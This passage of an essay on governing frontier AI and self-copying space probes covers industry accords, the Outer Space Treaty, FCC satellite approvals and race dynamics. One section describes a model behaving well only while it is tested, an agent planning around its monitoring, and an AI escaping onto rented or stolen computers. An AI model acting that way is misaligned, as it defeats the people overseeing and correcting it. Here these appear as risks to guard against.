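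Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, tried to address this problem in September with an open letter, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, for the industry to coordinate its pace and for governments to cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to the first, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match it. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down. Evaluators could make cheating harder to hide, which the biological weapons treaty never did, but they cannot make a company stop.

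At the end of the month, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump at the White House. It covers internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. The halt of 1974 was voluntary too, but these companies have far more to gain by breaking their commitments than the biologists did, because they compete for customers and investment worth many billions of dollars. The United States and China also agreed in September to set up a channel for discussing AI incidents, which is more like the naval agreement of 1972 than a limit on technology.

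Companies that did not sign remain free to go ahead, and several release models that anyone can download. In late September, the leading closed model, which users can reach only through the company that owns it, scored 58 on an index run by the firm Artificial Analysis. The Chinese company Xiaomi claimed a score of 46 for its best open model. Klyman and Piliero observed in 2024 that many models only one generation behind the leaders were free to download. Restricting access to the best models therefore delays the spread of their abilities, but nobody can recall an open model with the same abilities once it is released.

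### Losing control of the AI itself

Most of these measures concern who has AI and what they do with it. But a company can lose control of a model that no one else has, if the model pursues something the company did not want. Export controls don't address that danger when the company is already allowed to have the chips.

Neither nuclear energy nor genetic engineering is a close precedent for controlling AI. Castle Bravo and Chernobyl surprised the people in charge, but a bomb or a reactor does not try to get around its safety systems. Engineered organisms are a little closer, since they can reproduce and evolve. Bacteria evolve resistance to antibiotics, but they cannot anticipate the next drug. An AI agent might work out how its owners monitor it and plan accordingly.

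Safety tests on AI are harder to trust than measurements of uranium, because a model that recognises a test might behave well until the test is over. Researchers would need ways to examine how a model reaches its decisions, as well as what it does. Nuclear inspectors have never needed anything similar, although they have often dealt with people who lied.

Measures against one kind of loss can make the other more likely. If only two or three companies are allowed to build the most capable models, fewer criminals and governments can misuse them, but fewer independent researchers can look for faults. Publishing a model lets thousands of people study it, but no one can recall it if they find something wrong. Letting outside researchers study a model under supervision, without giving them a copy, avoids part of this conflict.

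Control over chips and electricity helps with both problems. An AI that escaped from its owners would still have to run on machines that people build and power. Operators could shut down the data centres they knew about, although copies on rented or stolen computers would be harder to find. This safeguard would disappear if machines could make their own chips and power supplies, as a self-copying probe would have to.

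## Could expansion into space be governed before it begins?

Nobody can yet build a self-copying probe, so governments still have time to decide who may launch one. They can build on the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, which makes each country responsible for whatever its citizens send into space.

### What the Outer Space Treaty would require

More than 100 countries, including every major space power, have joined the Outer Space Treaty. The treaty is the first text in *United Nations Treaties and Principles on Outer Space*, published by the UN Office for Outer Space Affairs. Suppose an American company wants to send a machine to an asteroid, where the machine will build copies of itself and launch them to other stars.

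Article VI makes the United States responsible for the company's activities and requires "authorization and continuing supervision". The government could supervise the machine at the asteroid, but not copies at other stars, which radio messages take years to reach. A lawyer could therefore argue that no government may approve a launch if it cannot supervise what follows. No court has ruled on the point, but it is probably the best argument for prevention under the treaty.

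Article II of the Outer Space Treaty bans national appropriation "by means of use or occupation, or by any other means". No country may claim an asteroid, but lawyers disagree about whether mining one is allowed. Since 2015 American law has let citizens own what they extract, much as a fishing crew owns its catch without owning the sea. The comparison is weaker for a machine that uses up the whole asteroid. Similarly, a Dyson swarm that consumed Mercury would leave none of the planet for others to use, even if nobody had claimed it.

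Under Article VIII, landing or building an object on another world doesn't change who owns it, so the copies would probably belong to the company. A country also keeps "jurisdiction and control" over the launched objects on its register. It is unclear whether that covers a millionth-generation copy, which was never launched from Earth. Under Article VII, the launching country must pay for damage to other countries and their people, but not for harm to anyone else, such as an alien civilisation.

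Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty requires countries to avoid the "harmful contamination" of other worlds and to consult other countries before an activity that might interfere with those countries' peaceful use of space. Other governments can ask for talks, but they have no veto. The treaty has no inspectorate, and a country can leave it with one year's notice.

### Rules for microbes and Moon bases

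Scientists have worked out in detail what counts as contamination by microbes. The Committee on Space Research (COSPAR), an international scientific body, publishes planetary protection guidelines that sort missions by destination and purpose. A craft that flies past the Sun needs no special cleaning, while a Mars lander may carry only a limited number of bacterial spores. For Jupiter's moon Europa, planners have aimed to keep the chance of contaminating its ocean below one in 10,000 per mission.

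The guidelines aren't legally binding, although the main space agencies follow them. Private missions are harder to check. In 2019 an Israeli lander crashed on the Moon carrying thousands of tardigrades, animals less than a millimetre long that can survive being dried out. The American foundation that supplied them had not told the lander's operators. The tardigrades probably did no harm, but the episode shows how easily the people responsible for a launch can miss a small payload.

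A sterile self-copying machine could meet COSPAR's microbe limits and still consume the asteroid it landed on. Those limits exist because microbes multiply, so the same reasoning could extend to machines that copy themselves. The one-in-10,000 standard would have to be much stricter, however, because a self-copying machine repeats the risk with each copy.

The Artemis Accords, which the United States and seven partners signed in 2020, resemble a code of conduct for Moon bases. More than 50 countries have now signed, but China and Russia have not. Signatories promise to share information about their activities and set up "safety zones" where others should avoid harmful interference. They also accept that extracting resources is not in itself national appropriation. The accords don't limit how much anyone may extract, and a factory that doubled in size every year would need an ever larger safety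 zone.

The Moon Agreement of 1979 goes further. Its members promise to create an international system for managing resources when mining is about to become feasible. Fewer than 20 countries belong, and none of the leading space powers does. The agreement also applies only within the Solar System.

### A million satellites and one regulator

In practice, national regulators decide what may go into space. In January 2026 SpaceX asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses radio use in the United States, to approve up to a million satellites for AI computing. The FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX’s Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026) quotes the company as calling them a "first step" towards a civilisation that can use the Sun's full power. TechRadar's *FCC clears SpaceX's 1-million-satellite Starmind constellation* reports that about 17,000 satellites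 of all kinds were operating by late November.

SpaceX's proposal for one million data center satellites drew more than 1,500 public comments, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX Receives Government Approval to Launch Space Data Centers* (2026). Amazon's satellite business, the operator Viasat and the American Astronomical Society asked the FCC to reject it, the Los Angeles Times reported in *SpaceX gets approval for 1 million data center satellites* (2026). The FCC approved the proposal on 25 November. Smith (2026) writes in *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers* that the commission considered effects on astronomy and the environment to be outside its jurisdiction.

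In its approval, the FCC accepted SpaceX's plan for avoiding debris only for satellites below 600 kilometres, and the company must apply again before going higher, according to International Business Times UK's *Donald Trump's FCC Clears Elon Musk's Million-Satellite Plan Despite Concerns Over Collisions* (2026). In January the FCC had likewise allowed 7,500 more of SpaceX's Starlink internet satellites and postponed a decision on the rest.

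Regulators can approve satellites in stages and learn from the first batch because every further satellite needs another launch. This approach would not work for a machine that builds its own successors, which needs permission only once. American launch licences also cover only launches from Earth, so they would not apply to a craft built in one of SpaceX's proposed lunar factories and launched from the Moon.

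The FCC's deadlines push companies to hurry. SpaceX must have one satellite working by November 2033, 100,000 by 2035, half a million by 2038 and the full million by 2040. Going from half a million to a million in two years works out to about 680 launched a day. SpaceX had asked for an exemption from the usual deadlines, which are meant to stop companies from holding frequencies that others could use. Such deadlines are sensible for radio, but a similar rule for asteroids or stars would penalise anyone who waited.

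Other countries have little say. In July the FCC approved a test of an orbiting mirror that would light up solar farms at night. The News International's *FCC approvals can transform Earth's night sky, experts warn* quotes a campaigner who says liability under the treaty covers collisions but not unwanted light. Slovakia and the International Astronomical Union had proposed restrictions to the UN's space committee in June, but an astronomer working on the proposal doubted that agreement would come in time. *SATCON2*, an earlier report on satellites and astronomy by Green, Allen and colleagues, recommended gradually replacing the first-come, first-served allocation of orbits with a fairer system.

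None of these regulators has to ask whether a machine can copy itself, how many copies it may make, what it will do while out of contact, or whether anyone can stop it. An applicant could truthfully answer every question about radio and debris without mentioning any of this.

### A long reflection

Toby Ord argued in *The Precipice* (2020) that humanity should first make itself safe from extinction, then take time to work out what future it wants before doing anything irreversible on a large scale. He calls this period the long reflection. Ordinary life, trade and science would continue during it, but nobody would send out machines that could settle the Galaxy. The philosopher William MacAskill has defended a similar idea.

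Advocates of delaying expansion argue mainly that people have often been badly wrong about morality. Most societies once accepted slavery, and later generations could correct this because slaveholders had not made their views permanent. Self-copying probes might make the views of whoever launched them permanent. Waiting would also lose little, because so few galaxies move out of reach each year.

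Robin Hanson objected in 2021 that only a powerful world government could stop everyone from making irreversible changes for so long, and that such a government might never give up its power. The objection is serious if the aim is to pause every change that might be permanent, including changes in culture, politics and biology. A ban on launching self-copying probes would need much less power, because governments would have to monitor launchers and factories off Earth but not what people say or how they live.

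Even a narrow ban would have to last a long time. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has been in force since 1970, and a thousand-year period of reflection would need an agreement that lasted about 18 times as long as that treaty has so far. As technology improved, smaller groups might also become able to break the ban.

Another objection is that today's institutions are unfit to decide. The UN's space committee works by consensus, so one member can block a decision, and many of the governments on it don't answer to voters. Dividing the Galaxy permanently now would favour whoever happens to be powerful in the 2020s. This is a strong argument against dividing up other stars, but it also supports a temporary ban on settling them, which would leave the decision to later institutions.

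MacAskill's essay *How to Make the Future Better*, written for the research group Forethought, proposes that major new laws and institutions expire unless people renew them. He cites Intelsat, an international satellite network that governments set up under interim agreements. Talks on a permanent arrangement began five years later, and the arrangement took effect four years after that. The temporary start helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

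The rules for what happens after such an agreement expires matter as much as the expiry date. If the limits on launches lapse whenever talks fail, a country that is ready to launch has a reason to make the talks fail. New START expired in much this way, but governments can negotiate new limits on warheads, while they could not bring back a probe launched after the limits lapsed. It would be safer to let agreements about ownership expire but keep the ban on launches in force until governments replace it.

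### Agreeing before anyone is ahead

A long reflection might come too late if someone gains control of the Solar System first. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the intelligence explosion* that AI able to speed up research could compress a century of technological progress into about a decade. They list races to grab resources in space among the resulting dangers, and argue that people cannot leave all of these problems to future AI systems.

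In the Forethought essay, MacAskill gives two reasons for setting rules early. First, the Sun emits more than a billion times the energy that reaches Earth, so a country or company that captured much of it could outgrow all its rivals without fighting them. Second, almost all the resources anyone will ever use lie outside the Solar System, so how people first divide them could matter for a very long time.

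He suggests banning ownership of some kinds of resources, or requiring several countries to approve large projects. New space laws could also require international agreement for travel beyond the Solar System, or allow it only for science. He thinks such a clause might meet little resistance now, because few officials expect anyone to need it soon.

An exception for science would be difficult to apply to self-copying probes, because probes that built telescopes at every star would also have settled those stars. A better test is whether a craft carries equipment to copy itself, because inspectors can check that before launch. This test would still allow single-use probes like the Voyagers.

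MacAskill also suggests limits that start only when the space economy reaches 1 per cent of the Earth's. Nobody would have to give up anything today, which should make agreement easier. But if the space economy doubled every year, it would grow from 1 per cent to the size of today's world economy in less than seven years. Intelsat took nine years to get from its first agreement to its permanent one. Governments would therefore need to write the rules before the space economy reaches the threshold. The members of the Moon Agreement did not write theirs in advance.

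A later episode of Forethought's podcast discusses what the first to industrialise space would gain: scarce orbits, more chances to learn from mistakes, and material that doesn't have to be launched from Earth. *3 stages of competition for the long term future* expects one group to outgrow the rest by taking resources in space. A reader replied that growth on Earth might give someone a decisive lead first, in which case agreements about AI would matter more than agreements about asteroids.

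80,000 Hours' *Space governance* argues that countries and companies probably couldn't agree on a long delay, because they have too much to gain from space. It recommends settling property and weapons rules in advance. Such rules could help if expansion starts anyway, but someone would have to enforce them, and the first group to leave may have little reason to obey them.

### When a head start becomes permanent

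How much an early launch gains depends on whether someone else can build a faster probe. If the first probe leaves *h* years earlier at speed *v*₁, and the second flies at a higher speed *v*₂, the second catches up at a distance of

d = hv₁v₂/(v₂ − v₁)

light-years, with both speeds as fractions of light speed. A second probe that leaves ten years later at 99 per cent gives these results (arithmetic):

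| First probe's speed | Distance at which the second catches up | Years after the second launch |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 light-years | 1.1 |
| 50% | 10 light-years | 10 |
| 80% | 42 light-years | 42 |
| 90% | 99 light-years | 100 |
| 98% | 970 light-years | 980 |
| 99% | never | never |

If the first group launched probes in every direction at 80 per cent of light speed, they would reach about 1,200 of the Galaxy's 100 billion or more stars before faster probes launched later passed them. A group that wants distant stars therefore gains little by launching a slower probe early.

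A probe that launches later may arrive sooner if it is faster. A journey of 65,000 light-years takes about 15,600 years less at 99 per cent of light speed than at 80 per cent, so the faster probe arrives first if it launches less than 15,600 years after the slower one. Andrew Kennedy published a version of this "wait calculation" for interstellar travel in 2006. While speeds are still improving quickly, there is less reason to break a moratorium, because anyone who launches early will probably be overtaken.

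This protection disappears near the speed of light. Going from 99.9 per cent to almost light speed would save only 65 years on the same journey. A rival who launched at the same speed ten years later would stay ten years behind, and even a one-day lead would be enough to reach every target first. Each side would then have a reason to launch as soon as it could, for fear that the other was about to.

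Launching first is a less absolute advantage for probes that stop on the way to copy themselves. Copying lowers their average speed, so a later fleet with faster factories could still overtake them. Arriving first also secures a star only if the machines there can keep it. No one could launch to every galaxy in a single day, so a rival with half of the Dyson swarm could send its own probes to galaxies the leader had not yet targeted. Much of the competition would therefore be for control of the swarm and its launchers, long before the first probe left.

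Rivals have a good reason to make a deal before that point. Suppose two equal sides would race for the galaxies, each with a 50 per cent chance of winning them all. If each values twice as many galaxies twice as much, a guaranteed half is worth as much as the gamble, and worth more if the race might end in a war that destroys both.

Overconfidence could prevent the deal. If each side thought it had an 80 per cent chance of winning, each would want 80 per cent of the galaxies. They could agree on a division only if they put the risk of mutual destruction at 37.5 per cent or higher, because only then would each expect to gain no more than half the galaxies by fighting. The best time to negotiate is therefore while neither side has much reason to think it is ahead.

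### What inspectors could see

Rivals would also need to know whether the other side was keeping its word. MacAskill thinks this is easier to check for industry than for software, because factories and power stations are visible and take time to build. Countries that can see what the others are doing can keep holding back, year after year, as long as the others do too.

Fast, heavy probes would be very hard to hide. Even with a perfectly efficient launcher, accelerating one of Armstrong and Sandberg's 15-ton fusion probes to 80 per cent of light speed would take as much energy as humanity now uses in about 17 months. Accelerating their 5-kilogram antimatter probe to 99 per cent would take about 38 hours of humanity's energy use, not counting the energy to make the antimatter. A magnetic launcher as long as the distance from the Earth to the Sun would also be easy to detect.

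Small, slow probes are much easier to conceal. Accelerating a ten-kilogram probe to 1 per cent of light speed takes about as much energy as humanity uses in two seconds. Spread over a year, that is less than 1.5 megawatts. Even if the launcher wastes 99 per cent of the energy, one power station could supply the roughly 140 megawatts needed.

Slow probes are the easiest to catch. A craft travelling at 10 per cent of light speed could catch a probe travelling at 1 per cent in little more than a year, even if the probe had a ten-year head start. But somebody would have to notice the launch and track a small, cold object, so inspectors would do better to look for the factory that made it.

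Waste heat could reveal some factories. Astronomers already fear that heat from SpaceX's satellites will interfere with infrared telescopes, according to International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Plan for 1 Million Satellites Could Waste Taxpayer Dollars* (2026). A small factory on an asteroid would be harder to detect. At the Earth's distance from the Sun, an asteroid one kilometre wide receives about a gigawatt of sunlight, and NASA's seed factory would use at most about 1 per cent of that. If the factory ran on sunlight that the asteroid would have absorbed anyway, it would add no heat.

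A self-replicating factory on an asteroid could not stay hidden if it kept growing. After ten doublings, NASA's design would need about 12 square kilometres of solar cells, nearly four times the asteroid's surface area. Telescopes should be able to see that, but by then there would be about a thousand times as much machinery to deal with as in the original seed.

Inspection visits could catch the problem earlier. Article XII of the Outer Space Treaty lets other members' representatives visit installations on the Moon and other celestial bodies, on a reciprocal basis and with reasonable notice. It doesn't mention factories floating freely in space, and a trip to an asteroid can take months or years. Inspectors could instead stay at large sites permanently, or leave cameras and sensors there, as the IAEA does at nuclear plants.

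Inspectors would find software much harder to check than hardware. A factory that makes mining robots and solar panels might need only new instructions and a supply of chips to start copying itself. As long as chips have to come from Earth, inspectors can count shipments and compare them with what the factory is supposed to be making. They would lose that check if the factory made its own chips, so a treaty could require much stricter inspection once chip production begins off Earth.

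### Who would have to agree

At first, a few governments could regulate most of the expansion. The United States and China matter most, followed by Russia, India, Japan and the European countries. Companies would not need a separate treaty, because Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty already makes governments responsible for them. Smith reports that five of the nine companies planning data centres in orbit are American, so US licensing rules would cover more than half of them.

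A commenter on *Space governance problem profile* argues that American policy is a more practical target than a broad international agreement. The United States could, for example, refuse to license self-copying machines as long as China did the same. This would be quicker than waiting for consensus at the UN. But two governments would be deciding for everyone else, and other countries might refuse to follow rules they had not helped write.

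The list would get longer as launches became cheaper. It would also have to include any settlement able to make its own chips and power supplies, since nobody on Earth could stop it by cutting off shipments. Governments will find a ban easiest to agree on and enforce while everyone who might break it still depends on supplies from Earth.
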